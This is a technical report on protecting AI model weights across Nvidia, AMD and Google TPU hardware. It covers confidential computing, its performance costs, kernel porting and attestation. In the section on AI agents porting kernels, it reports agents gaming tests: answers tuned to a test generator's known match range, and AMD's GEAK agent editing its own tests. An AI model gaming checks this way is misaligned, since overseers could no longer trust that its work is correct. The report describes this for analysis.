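The first version of this protection covered a single Hopper GPU, such as an H100, which is far too small for a trillion-parameter model. Nvidia later added a mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. To improve performance, this mode does not encrypt data on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. During normal serving, NVLink mostly carries intermediate results, so tapping it would expose users' data more readily than the weights.

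Blackwell servers encrypt NVLink traffic as well and can protect up to eight GPUs together. Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, enough for the 1 TB model. But the protection also depends on the driver, and Nvidia says release 580 supported it on only one Blackwell GPU at a time.

| System | GPUs protected together | Data between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, original mode | 1 | None |
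| Hopper, eight-GPU mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

It is less clear whether the racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs support confidential computing. They use Nvidia's Grace CPU, whose design was final before Arm finished its standard for protected virtual machines, according to a reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*. Supermicro's *Secure AI* nevertheless advertises confidential computing on the GB300 rack. Nvidia's 2026 list of Blackwell products that support the feature includes only the eight-GPU servers and the RTX PRO 6000 card. A developer should ask for a valid attestation report from a GB300 rack before putting secret weights on it.

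For the Vera Rubin generation, Nvidia replaced Grace with a CPU that supports confidential computing. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that an Nvidia executive described the result as the first protected environment to cover a whole rack. Besides the GPUs, the rack has 36 CPUs and the switches that connect the GPUs. One challenge, according to the abstract of a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), is attesting dozens of these devices as a single system. If the developer's policy requires every device to pass attestation, one switch with outdated firmware could keep the whole rack from receiving the key.

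### What the protection costs

The published tests cover Hopper and Blackwell. The losses range from almost nothing to more than a third:

| Test | GPUs | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Patched SGLang, another model | Under 1% in most cases |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | 229-billion-parameter model, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
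| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Same model and answer length | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5 397B, various loads | 1.0–7.5% |

In confidential mode, the GPU does arithmetic as fast as usual, but the encrypted connections around it cause delays. Asad and Grunseid found that each kernel launch took about 12 microseconds longer. With vLLM, which splits its CUDA graph into many pieces, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 launches per step. That adds 185 × 12 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds, close to the 2.28 milliseconds they measured. Output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, a loss of 33%. When they put a whole step of their test program into one graph, the program ran only about 4% slower in confidential mode.

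SGLang lost time for another reason. It normally copies each new token back to the host while the GPU works on the next one, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid fixed this by moving the copying to a separate worker. This change was not yet standard in the main serving programs in mid-2026, so a developer who only switched on confidential mode could lose a third of the throughput. On several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic becomes the main cause of the slowdown. It has the most effect while the model processes the prompt, so the slowdown is greater for short answers.

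These figures come from interested parties. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and Nvidia tested its own product. Nvidia's headline figure is up to 98% of normal performance, but its table includes a loss of 7.5%. In both sets of results, a well-tuned service with long answers loses only a few per cent.

Nvidia's test and SemiAnalysis's comparison of TPUs and GPUs used the same Qwen model with 8-bit weights. In SemiAnalysis's comparison, the B300 cost $0.276 per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user. A 1.0–7.5% loss of throughput would raise this to between $0.279 and $0.298. An untuned system that lost 35% would cost about $0.42, and the extra $0.15 is more than the $0.095 that moving to Ironwood would save.

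Loading the weights also takes longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 GB per second from host to GPU, compared with 51.6 GB per second without it. If eight GPUs each load 125 GB of a 1 TB model in parallel, loading takes 13 to 36 seconds instead of about 2.5. The delay matters little for a service that runs for days, but it matters much more for one that keeps replacing one model with another on the same GPU. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested such a service on an H100 and got 45–70% more throughput with confidential mode off, which means that turning it on reduced throughput by 31–41%.

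Confidential mode may also make large services less efficient, an effect that none of these tests measured. It blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory, so data for another server has to pass through both hosts. This makes it harder to process prompts on one server and generate answers on another. Splitting the work this way helped Nvidia's GB300 racks beat Ironwood on cost, so a developer could lose some of that advantage by turning on confidential mode.

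### What stays outside the protection

Nvidia says confidential computing isn't meant to stop denial of service or sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have since shown physical attacks on protected memory. Nvidia also warns that the protection doesn't fix application flaws or secure the network and storage outside the protected machine. A flaw in vLLM or Triton can therefore expose the weights even on a machine that has passed every check.

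Outsiders also have trouble checking the design. Gu and colleagues could read and modify the source code of only one component, Nvidia's GPU kernel module, and had to infer much of how the rest worked. They found that a malicious host could alter some status signals, although signatures stopped the host from changing the commands. They reported their findings to Nvidia. Their study covered one H100 at a time, so it provides little evidence about protection across a Blackwell server or a Rubin rack.

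To prevent leaks, confidential mode turns off the counters that engineers use to see why a kernel is slow. Nvidia provides a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. Engineers can use it with an open-weight model, and the developer's key policy should block the release of secret weights to a GPU in that mode. The key broker can enforce this rule automatically because the GPU includes its security settings in the signed report.

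### The specialists a developer needs

Kernel engineers write and tune the code for each GPU generation. Serving engineers maintain vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, including any patches for confidential mode. Neither group needs routine access to secret weights, but both write code that later runs on the machines that hold the weights.

Platform engineers maintain drivers, firmware and virtual machines that have to work together. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for one version of its confidential containers software list nine supported components, from the host's operating system to the protocol for requesting keys. A security update to one of them can change the measurements that the key broker expects. Somebody then has to approve the new values before the servers can load the model again.

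That approval is the most sensitive job in the stack. Nvidia's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* includes setting up the key broker, writing its policies and troubleshooting attestation. An attacker who controls the policy can approve malicious software, and the broker will then send it the key. Requiring two people to approve each change would reduce this risk, though it would slow urgent patches.

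### One chip family from many operators

Developers can rent Nvidia GPUs from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and from specialised clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda. Anthropic also rents them from SpaceX. Each operator has its own stack, though the CUDA code stays largely the same.

The hardware around the GPUs also differs between operators. Intel and AMD hosts produce different attestation evidence, so the key broker needs rules for both. Google offers protected virtual machines with H100s and Intel's TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle are among the first users of Nvidia's new optical network switches, according to Nvidia, and other operators may run different network equipment. Some operators may not offer confidential mode on the GPUs a developer wants. Nvidia's container software requires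 all GPUs on a host to use the mode, and a virtual machine with several GPUs has to take all of the host's GPUs. A developer may therefore have to rent a whole server to protect a model that needs only part of one.

Confidential computing makes an extra operator easier to secure because its administrators can no longer read the weights directly. Hijacked accounts and physical access remain risks.

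With the costs used earlier (*f* for a chip family, *o* for an operator and *s* for a stack), securing Nvidia GPUs from four operators costs *f* + 4*o* + 4*s*. Securing Nvidia GPUs and Trainium chips from AWS alone costs 2*f* + *o* + 2*s*. The Nvidia-only fleet is cheaper to secure only if *f* is greater than 3*o* + 2*s*, meaning that adding a chip family costs more than adding three operators and two stacks. A developer that avoids other chips for security may therefore have more to secure if it has to rent from several more operators to get enough Nvidia GPUs.

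## AMD Instinct: open software and another set of number formats

Of the other three chip families, AMD's Instinct GPUs are the closest to Nvidia's. Both designs run thousands of small threads in groups, and the main serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, work on both. A developer that moves a model from Nvidia to AMD can therefore keep most of its PyTorch code, but has to replace the driver, libraries, compiler and kernels underneath it.

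AMD's software platform is called ROCm. Programmers write kernels for it in HIP, a language modelled closely on CUDA, and a tool called hipify translates CUDA source code into HIP. Much of the translation is renaming. For instance, `cudaMalloc`, which reserves GPU memory, becomes `hipMalloc`.

### Why translated kernels need rewriting

A translated kernel still contains choices that its author made for Nvidia hardware. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from AMD, lists tile sizes, memory layouts and assumptions about thread groups among the choices that can make such code run slowly or fail to compile.

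Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while Instinct GPUs up to the MI355X use groups of 64. Kernels often add up one number from each thread by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. That takes five rounds for 32 threads and six for 64. A kernel with five rounds built in would add up only half of a 64-thread group and return a wrong total.

The MI455X, the GPU in AMD's new Helios rack, uses groups of 32, according to AMD. This removes one obstacle to running Nvidia code but creates one for older AMD code. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that the MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so each needs its own kernels and tests. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, has an instruction set close to Blackwell's. A developer that runs both AMD generations therefore has to review two sets of kernels,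 even though it is securing a single chip family.

Some developers avoid part of this work by writing kernels in Triton, a Python-based language that compiles for both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. These kernels still need tuning for each chip.

AMD's compiler turns a kernel into a code object, a file of machine instructions for one GPU target. Targets include gfx942 (MI300X and MI325X), gfx950 (MI355X) and gfx1250 (MI455X). Code objects normally contain no weights, so the main risk to them is tampering. The weights are stored in separate files and must be converted for one AMD generation.

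### One byte with two values

Developers often store weights in an 8-bit format called E4M3, which has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. Except for the smallest numbers and a few special codes, the value is:

value = ± 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + fraction/8)

The bias is a fixed number that sets the format's range. It is 7 on Nvidia's H100 and in the common standard from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group. AMD's MI300 generation uses a variant called FNUZ, with a bias of 8. AMD's *Data types and precision support* confirms that the MI300's 8-bit encodings differ from the H100's. According to AMD's *Low precision floating point types*, the MI300 generation supports only FNUZ in hardware and the MI355X's generation supports only the OCP standard. The MI455X also uses the OCP standard.

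Take the byte 00111000. Its exponent bits, 0111, make 7, and its fraction is zero. An H100 reads it as 2^(7−7), or 1.0. An MI300X reads it as 2^(7−8), or 0.5. A few bytes differ in other ways:

| Stored byte | H100 and MI355X | MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| 00111000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 01111110 | 448 | 224 |
| 01111111 | Not a number | 240 |
| 10000000 | −0 | Not a number |

"Not a number" is a code for an invalid result, and any sum that includes it also becomes invalid. If a server loaded H100 weights on an MI300X without converting them, the chip would read the byte 10000000 as "not a number", and a single such byte could ruin an answer. Without one, the fault would be harder to notice, because every weight in the affected layers would be half its correct value.

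The conversion is simple and lossless because 8-bit weights come with scale factors, and the true weight is the stored number times its scale. The software can leave the bits alone, double every scale and replace each 10000000 with 00000000. A stored 1.0 with a scale of 0.02 then becomes 0.5 with a scale of 0.04, so the true weight is still 0.02. In vLLM, *Using MI300 FP8 format on ROCm for block_quant* added a conversion to AMD's format for weights that share scales in blocks. Its author, gshtras, called the change essential for running DeepSeek V3.

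The developer still has to recheck the model's answers, because equivalent weights can give slightly different answers on different chips. During serving, the GPU also rounds intermediate results to 8 bits, and it rounds them differently when the maximum is 240 instead of 448. As main-horse points out in *A minor point about precision*, the chips also add up products with different precision.

Converting 4-bit weights from Nvidia's NVFP4 format to MXFP4 can lose information because MXFP4's shared scales, unlike NVFP4's, must be powers of two. For example, an NVFP4 weight stored as 3 with a scale of 1.5 represents 4.5, but the nearest MXFP4 value is 4. Shan and colleagues found that the MI355X supports only MXFP4, while the MI455X supports both formats. A developer that uses only the MI455X could in principle keep its Nvidia 4-bit weights and avoid this loss.

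Saving the converted weights speeds up the next start but creates another full copy to protect, as with Nvidia's refitted engines. Converting the weights in memory at each load avoids the extra copy.

### What AI agents can port

AI agents now do much of the work of porting software to AMD chips. Shan and colleagues report that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD GPUs. They report no speed or error figures, and a first working version can be far from ready for production.

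AMD has its own agent, GEAK, which writes and tunes kernels. According to Shan and colleagues, its logs include a rewritten kernel that made a whole service on the MI355X about 21.8% faster. Gains levelled off at about 10% on mixture-of-experts layers, in which only a few of the model's many sub-networks process each token.

Writing a correct kernel from scratch on the first attempt is harder. Liu and colleagues gave models 200 PyTorch tasks to rewrite in HIP. GPT-5's code compiled in 75.5% of cases but gave correct results in only 24%. A much smaller model that AMD had trained on AMD kernels reached 34%. When asked to speed up working HIP kernels, GPT-5 got 87% right, and its ten best were 1.32 times as fast on average. Typical failures included threads that didn't wait for each other and tile sizes that suited only common table shapes. The frontier models tested date from 2025 and had one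 try with no feedback, so the results understate what agents can do in late 2026.

Newer agents that work on a kernel for hours produce much larger gains. In *FastKernels* (2026), which did not specifically test porting to AMD, four agents made production kernels 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast. However, 26 of the 71 larger kernels that had beaten the originals failed when agents had also written their component parts. Testing each part separately had missed these errors.

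Code that avoids chip-specific features moves between AMD and Nvidia GPUs fairly well. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) took GPU programs that agents had written for AMD hardware and ran them on an Nvidia GH200. Of 512 programs without device-specific code, 493 stayed correct, and the other 19 would need debugging.

Agents also learn to pass tests without doing the job properly. In one *HPCAgent-Bench* task, a program had to find the first match in a list, and the test generator always put the match between 40% and 70% of the way through. Agents could read the generator's code, and 12 of 36 final answers searched that stretch first. They passed every generated test but would miss an earlier match. AMD had to stop GEAK from editing its own tests, and a related AMD tool checks for code that just prints "PASS".

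Formal proofs can catch errors that tests miss. In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch original, then checked the proofs with the proof checker Lean. Of ten production kernels from open-source serving software, nine passed and the tenth had a previously unknown data race, meaning its result could depend on which thread reached a memory cell first.

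### Cheaper porting, same security work

These results suggest that AI will make ports much cheaper. But cheaper ports would not lower the cost *f* used earlier, which covers the yearly security work for a chip family and does not include porting.

The review part of *f* could even grow. Zhang and colleagues note that agents can write kernels faster than experts can verify them, and each kernel runs on machines where the weights are readable. Their proofs help with correctness but are not a security review. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so rounding errors still need ordinary tests. They also don't rule out writes outside the memory the host has reserved for the kernel, which an attacker may be able to use to change other data.

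Responding to incidents also takes people who know the hardware, because someone has to work out whether a model's strange answers come from an accuracy bug, a leak or an attack. Shan and colleagues describe a bug in AMD's kernel library that made a model write fluent but wrong answers when it had few requests to process, and score zero on a set of maths problems. A kernel was reading memory before a valid value had been written there. AMD patched the bug in June 2026. Such memory can still hold data from earlier work, which is what LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD and other makers, exposed.

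A quick response also depends on automated tests, which show whether a patch breaks something else. In July 2026, SGLang's nightly MI455X build had no tests, and AMD hoped to have them by October. Shan and colleagues blame a shortage of stable GPU clusters inside AMD, which coding agents make worse because each agent needs GPUs to try out its code. Until such tests exist, a developer has to write its own, patch without checking whether something else breaks, or leave a known flaw unfixed.

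### Protections by GPU generation

AMD came to confidential computing on GPUs later than Nvidia. In March 2025, when the MI300 series was its newest, AMD's *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025) described this protection as something the company was still "advancing". Later GPUs have more security features:

| GPU | Protections AMD lists | Weights hidden from the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| MI300 series | Confidential computing still in development in March 2025 | No finished feature for this |
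| MI355X | Secure boot, signed device identity, separation of tenants, security for GPU-to-GPU links | Not through these features |
| MI350P | Similar, plus pairing with a CPU that protects virtual machines | In host memory |
| MI455X | Protected area on the GPU, attestation while running, memory encryption, encrypted links | By design, but availability is unclear |

The MI355X has features that block false firmware and keep other customers out. AMD says the chip's identity feature lets a customer verify that the GPU is genuine. An operator who controls the host could still read weights as they move to the GPU.

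AMD recommends pairing the MI350P with its EPYC 9005 processors, which encrypt the memory of a protected virtual machine. ServeTheHome notes that these CPUs also support Trusted I/O, a standard for extending that protection to an attached device. The CPU and GPU must both support the standard, so the CPU alone cannot protect weights in the GPU.

The MI455X is the first GPU in this list to provide the GPU's half of the arrangement. AMD describes a hardware root of trust, which blocks untrusted firmware, and a protected area with Trusted I/O. A protected virtual machine can extend across several GPUs, and a unit in each GPU can encrypt traffic to the others. This encryption is optional, so the developer's key policy should require it. AMD (2026) also lists memory encryption among Helios's features but does not specify whether it covers the GPU's HBM, the host's memory or both.

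Helios racks are already running models for OpenAI and others, but AMD's launch documents give no date for when customers can turn on the full set of protections. Until a developer has released a test key to a whole rack through attestation, it should plan as if the operator can read the weights.

The rack also adds another supplier, Broadcom, which makes the twelve switches that connect the GPUs. Each pair of switches has its own small computer and boot disk. A developer should either confirm that the traffic stays encrypted inside the switches or include them in its checks.

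### Does open code help the defender or the thief?

AMD publishes the source code of its driver, its compiler and most of its kernels. Nvidia keeps more of its software closed, which limited what Gu and colleagues could establish about its confidential computing.

A developer can read the code of AMD's driver, compile its own copy, and make its key broker accept only that build. It can also fix a flaw without waiting for AMD's next release. Shan and colleagues report that teams in China build many of ROCm's most important parts. A developer worried about theft by the Chinese state can inspect that code before using it.

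Attackers can also read the code. A public fix is especially useful to them because it shows where the flaw was, and servers that have not installed it are still vulnerable. AI speeds up this analysis. Closed drivers delay attackers somewhat, but a capable attacker can often find the same change by comparing two compiled versions.

The benefit therefore depends on how fast the developer patches. A developer whose engineers review the code and install fixes within days probably gains from openness, but one that installs updates months late may be worse off, since attackers can use every published fix to find a flaw its systems still have. The most capable states can analyse closed software anyway, so secrecy gives the least protection against the attackers that large AI developers worry about most.

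AMD's stack is also not fully open. AMD ships its GPU firmware as compiled files that customers cannot easily read, although it says it hires outside reviewers to check firmware and hardware. The public kernel library also contains at least one compiled code object for the MI455X, which reviewers have to reverse-engineer from machine instructions.

### A customer revealed by public code

Public development can also reveal business plans. On 20 July 2026, SemiAnalysis announced that Anthropic would become an AMD customer, based on code that a senior director in AMD's AI business had put on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. 赵 reported the inference that day in *Anthropic被曝测试AMD GPU，AI巨头正在系统性降低单一算力依赖*. Two days later, AMD (2026) announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 series chips, starting in the first half of 2027. The two companies also plan to use Claude to speed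 up ROCm's development.

The code revealed little new information. Wccftech's *AMD’s Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer* (2026) had reported such a deal in April, and SemiAnalysis had already included it in its forecasts. But an attacker who saw the code would have learned, months before the first deployment, which hardware and drivers to study.

Joint work on kernels can reveal technical secrets too. In AMD's public code, Shan and colleagues found an unfinished MI455X kernel tuned for the 384 experts in DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek publishes its models, so this exposed no secrets. A similar kernel for a secret model could reveal the model's number of experts and layer sizes.

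A developer can keep such kernels in a private copy of the code, but then it has to merge every public update and security fix into that copy itself. AMD had this extra work with its own version of NIXL, an Nvidia library that moves data between servers, which it maintained separately until Nvidia's maintainers accepted its changes in June 2026.

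## Google TPU: whole-program compilation and the single-family alternative

On a GPU, the host usually launches a model's kernels one after another, or records a sequence of them to replay. For a TPU, the XLA compiler turns a whole step of the model, such as producing the next token for a batch of requests, into a single program for a fixed arrangement of chips. The host starts that program and passes it the data.

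Google designs the TPU, writes its compiler and serves its Gemini models mainly on TPUs in its own data centers. Of the large developers, it comes closest to using one chip family and one operator.

### From Python to one program

Engineers often write TPU code in JAX, Google's Python framework for numerical computing. JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation* describes four stages:

1. JAX traces the function, recording its operations for inputs of a particular shape and number type.
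2. It translates the record into StableHLO, the language that XLA takes as input.
3. XLA compiles the StableHLO code into an executable for the target chip.
4. The executable runs with the actual arrays as inputs.

Because XLA receives the whole computation, it can merge neighbouring operations and keep their intermediate results out of HBM. It also chooses how to split and pad arrays and when each operation runs, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. For a sharded model, the compiled program includes the transfers between chips, so it works only with that sharding arrangement. Toulme's *From JAX to VLIW* traces a small example down to the final machine code, which is made up of bundles of instructions that different parts of the chip execute simultaneously.

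JAX reaches the chip through PJRT, a standard interface between frameworks, compilers and runtimes. Google's TPU runtime library, libtpu, is on the other side of that interface. It loads programs, moves data and contains the TPU-specific part of the compiler. Google publishes much of XLA's source code but ships libtpu as a compiled file, so customers cannot easily review it.

Some operations, such as attention, still need hand-written kernels. Engineers write these in Pallas, an extension of JAX, and XLA places them inside the larger program.

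Developers who use vLLM can avoid most of this work. vLLM redesigned its TPU support to send every model through JAX to XLA, even models written in PyTorch. Google Cloud's *Run inference on Cloud TPU* now lists four routes, because vLLM and SGLang each work with either JAX or PyTorch. All four end in XLA, but each has its own code to patch. A developer can reduce the attack surface with little effort by choosing one route and blocking the others.

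### Whether the program contains the weights

A build server can normally compile a JAX program without holding the model's weights, because JAX needs only the shape and data type of each ordinary input. Nvidia's TensorRT needs a special method to compile without the weights.

Weights can still get into the program by accident if an engineer writes a function that takes only the user's prompt and reads the weights from a variable defined elsewhere in the code. JAX treats arrays read this way as constants. As of April 2026, it wrote their values by default into the code it gives XLA, according to JAX's *Handling of closed-over constants*. If the array was already on the TPU, JAX first copies it back to the host's memory, which exposes it there again.

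XLA may also do arithmetic on constants before the program runs. In one of JAX's examples, a function doubles an input fixed at 7, and the program contains only the result, 14. A security team searching a compiled file for the original weights could therefore miss them.

An optional setting makes JAX pass large constants as inputs, which keeps them out of cached programs. Small constants stay in the cached programs, and exported programs, which engineers save to run elsewhere, still contain all their constants. Google's *Export and serve a trained JAX model* presents export as one of four ways to serve a model, so exporting is not rare.

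JAX can log every captured constant above a chosen size. A developer could set its build system to stop whenever JAX logs one, and to reject any suspiciously large program file.

### How one model becomes 80 programs

A compiled TPU program accepts only inputs of a fixed shape. vLLM's *TPU Optimization Tips* (2025) explains that vLLM pads each input to one of several set lengths and compiles a program for each length. By default the lengths are powers of two, so an input of 300 tokens grows to 512. If the lengths are instead spaced 64 tokens apart, it grows only to 320, which wastes 20 positions instead of 212.

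Finer steps between lengths require more programs. Up to a limit of 8,192 tokens, powers of two starting at 16 give ten lengths, while steps of 128 give 67. The table uses ten lengths, but the other choices are made up, so its total is not a count from a real service.

| What varies | Choices | Programs so far | Stored versions of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request length | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Chip generation | 2 | 20 | 1 |
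| Chips per replica | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| Number format | 2 | 80 | 2 |

The 80 programs need only two stored versions of the weights if the weights are inputs, but if an engineer embeds the weights in the programs by mistake, the cache holds 80 copies. Keeping a second compiler version for a gradual rollout would double the number of programs again.

A fix to XLA requires recompiling all the programs. According to vLLM's *Google TPU*, a first launch takes 20 to 30 minutes and later ones take about 5, because the programs are cached. Each first launch covers all ten lengths, so the illustration needs eight first launches, or about four hours of machine time at 30 minutes each. Testing the answers takes more work than recompiling, because a compiler fault may appear only with certain shapes or settings, as happened with an XLA fault that affected Anthropic's Claude in August 2025.

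These waiting times are a good reason to share caches between servers. vLLM can write its cache to shared storage, and JAX can keep one in a Google Cloud Storage bucket, as JAX's *Persistent compilation cache* explains. But an attacker who can write to the bucket could replace a program with one that hides pieces of the weights in its output. Only build servers should be able to write there, and serving machines should check a signature before loading anything from it.

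### What Google documents about protecting TPUs

Google's servers contain a security chip called Titan, which sits between the boot storage and the main processors and checks the firmware. Caliptra, a component built into processors, including TPUs, signs measurements of their firmware. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) also describes custom circuit boards with the debugging ports removed. Google lists repair staff among the threats because they have a legitimate reason to open the machines. The document mentions CPUs and GPUs, but not TPUs, when it describes encrypting memory in use.

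Google went further with Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, which runs Gemini for phone features that handle private data, such as messages and screen content. Its CPU servers use AMD's protected virtual machines. Its TPU servers use what Google calls a hardened platform, available from the sixth TPU generation (Trillium). Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the protection as comparable to that of a typical protected area. Nobody can open a command line on these servers, even in an emergency, and data can leave only by approved routes. Google also lists memory encryption but does not say whether it covers the TPU's HBM.

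Each server gets its credentials only after attestation. Google compares the server's measurements with its own internal reference values, so outsiders cannot repeat the check. Google does publish fingerprints of the application software in a public ledger, and as of 2025 it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Google built these controls to protect users' data. They would also make it harder for an administrator to copy weights from a serving machine, but the published design does not cover weights in storage or during training.

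Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, 21 of them on the architecture (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*). They found a high level of protection against malicious insiders, but the servers trust each other only because Borg Prime, Google's central system for assigning work to machines, has vouched for them. Google as an organisation could make Borg Prime vouch for a modified server. Anderson and colleagues considered some such power unavoidable, since whoever designs and builds a chip can always add a hidden way to extract data.

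That limit matters a great deal for other developers, whose weights Google is not supposed to see, but little for Gemini, because Google already owns Gemini's weights and mainly has to stop individual employees and outside attackers.

### What an outside customer can check

A developer that rents TPUs for its own model gets less protection than Private AI Compute offers. Google does not let customers attach TPUs to its protected virtual machines, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google's newest confidential computing products for customers, which include Nvidia GPUs but no TPUs. The 8tx, Google's forthcoming TPU for confidential inference, may change this.

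| What the developer wants to know | Ordinary TPU rental | Nvidia GPU in a protected virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Which software handles the weights on the host | Has to trust Google | Can check an attestation report |
| Whether the accelerator is genuine and runs approved firmware | Has to trust Google | Can check a report signed with the GPU's own key |
| Whether Google's administrators can read the weights | Has to trust Google's internal controls | Hardware blocks them, barring a flaw or a physical attack |

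The right-hand column is of little use for a very large model. The two machine types that Google supports for hardware protection have one GPU each, an H100 with 80 GB or an RTX PRO 6000 with 96 GB, and customers cannot join them into clusters, so a 1 TB model does not fit. A developer that wants to protect such a model this way on Google's cloud would need a special arrangement.

In June 2026 Apple announced that new Apple models, built with the technology behind Gemini, would run in Google's cloud on Nvidia GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak users' data if compromised needs attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the machines and will publish all the software for inspection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say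 that Apple and Google wrote open-source host software for this system.

Apple did not explain in its announcement why it chose GPUs over TPUs, but its rule about independent vendors would be hard to meet on a TPU server because Google designs both the TPU and the Titan chip and also runs the machines. With Nvidia GPUs and Intel CPUs, an attacker inside Google would also have to defeat another company's hardware. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer, so the announcement shows what Google agreed to build but not how well it works.

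### How far Google still relies on one chip family

If Google served Gemini only on TPUs in its own buildings, its yearly security cost would be *f* + *o* + *s* (as defined earlier), the minimum for any developer. Google's actual arrangement in 2026 is more mixed.

Google has long run Nvidia GPUs beside its TPUs (Google, 2025), but the GPUs it rents to cloud customers do not need Gemini's weights. Since 2025, Google has also offered Gemini on Nvidia systems in customers' own data centers through Google Distributed Cloud, which puts the weights on machines in the customers' physical possession. Each site has its own administrators and locks. Nvidia's confidential computing helps protect the weights there, though it isn't meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

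Google has also agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for access to roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That comes to about $30 billion over 33 months. Each chip costs about $8,400 a month, or $11.50 an hour, including whatever else the contract covers.

*Google face à la pénurie de calcul* (Servan, 2026) describes the deal as a temporary answer to demand for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses. If Google serves Gemini on those chips, it adds a second chip family, a second operator and a second stack, which doubles its security cost to 2*f* + 2*o* + 2*s*. Google could avoid part of that increase by moving other GPU work to SpaceX and keeping Gemini in its own data centers, but this frees TPUs only if some of the work it moves was running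 on them.

The eighth generation of TPUs also has more than one designer. Broadcom designed the TPU 8t and MediaTek the TPU 8i, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. More companies therefore hold details of the hardware that an attacker might want. But having two competing design partners gives Google bargaining power more cheaply than adding another chip family would, since its engineers presumably still compile for both chips with XLA.

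### What Google gains and gives up

The security benefit of the TPU-only arrangement comes mostly from Google keeping everything in-house. When Gemini gives strange answers, Google's engineers can trace the problem from the model's code through XLA to the firmware without waiting for a supplier, and they can fix a flaw across the fleet on their own schedule. They don't need to share model-specific kernels with another chip company, and nobody at an outside cloud has administrative access.

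However, a serious flaw in the TPU, Titan or XLA could affect nearly every copy of Gemini at once. A developer with a tested second stack could move some traffic there while it fixed the first. Google's Nvidia deployments let it do some of this, but 110,000 GPUs are unlikely to replace its TPU fleet. The arrangement also has fewer independent checks, since Google designs the security chip, decides which measurements are acceptable and runs the service that compares them.

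Shortages are the more ordinary problem. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the company allocates TPUs first to the work needed to stay at the frontier of AI, then to products and cloud customers, according to Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers*. In July 2026, Alphabet's finance chief called outside capacity a "bridging strategy" while Google builds more of its own. Although Google designs the TPU, it could not get enough of them and had to rent its main rival's chips.

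### TPUs in buildings that Google does not run

Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that Google began delivering TPU systems to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue in 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* lists three ways customers can now get TPUs: renting them from Google, buying them (as Anthropic has done), or using a joint venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone.

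A purchased system comes with Google's system software and compilers, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). A developer that already uses TPUs at Google can therefore keep its toolchain, and the new site adds only *o* + *s* to its security costs.

The *o* may be larger than usual. Many of the protections that NCC Group reviewed depend on services inside Google, especially Borg Prime and the system that stores its keys. TPUs in another company's building could contact Google for approval, but this needs a network link, and a fault at Google could stop the service. Or the buyer could run its own attestation service, but it would need Google's reference values for the firmware. Google's papers on Private AI Compute describe neither arrangement. A developer should settle the arrangement before it signs, because otherwise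 it may have no way to check the machines before releasing its keys.

If the developer runs the data center itself, Google's staff lose everyday access to the machines that hold the developer's weights, which is a gain if the developer competes with Google. But the developer then has to secure the building, the administrator accounts and the network. Repairs need particular care because local disks, unlike HBM, keep their contents without power, so a faulty server should not go back to the supplier with readable weights on its disks. With the Blackstone venture, or Oracle from 2027, the developer has to trust Google for the chips and another company for everything around them.

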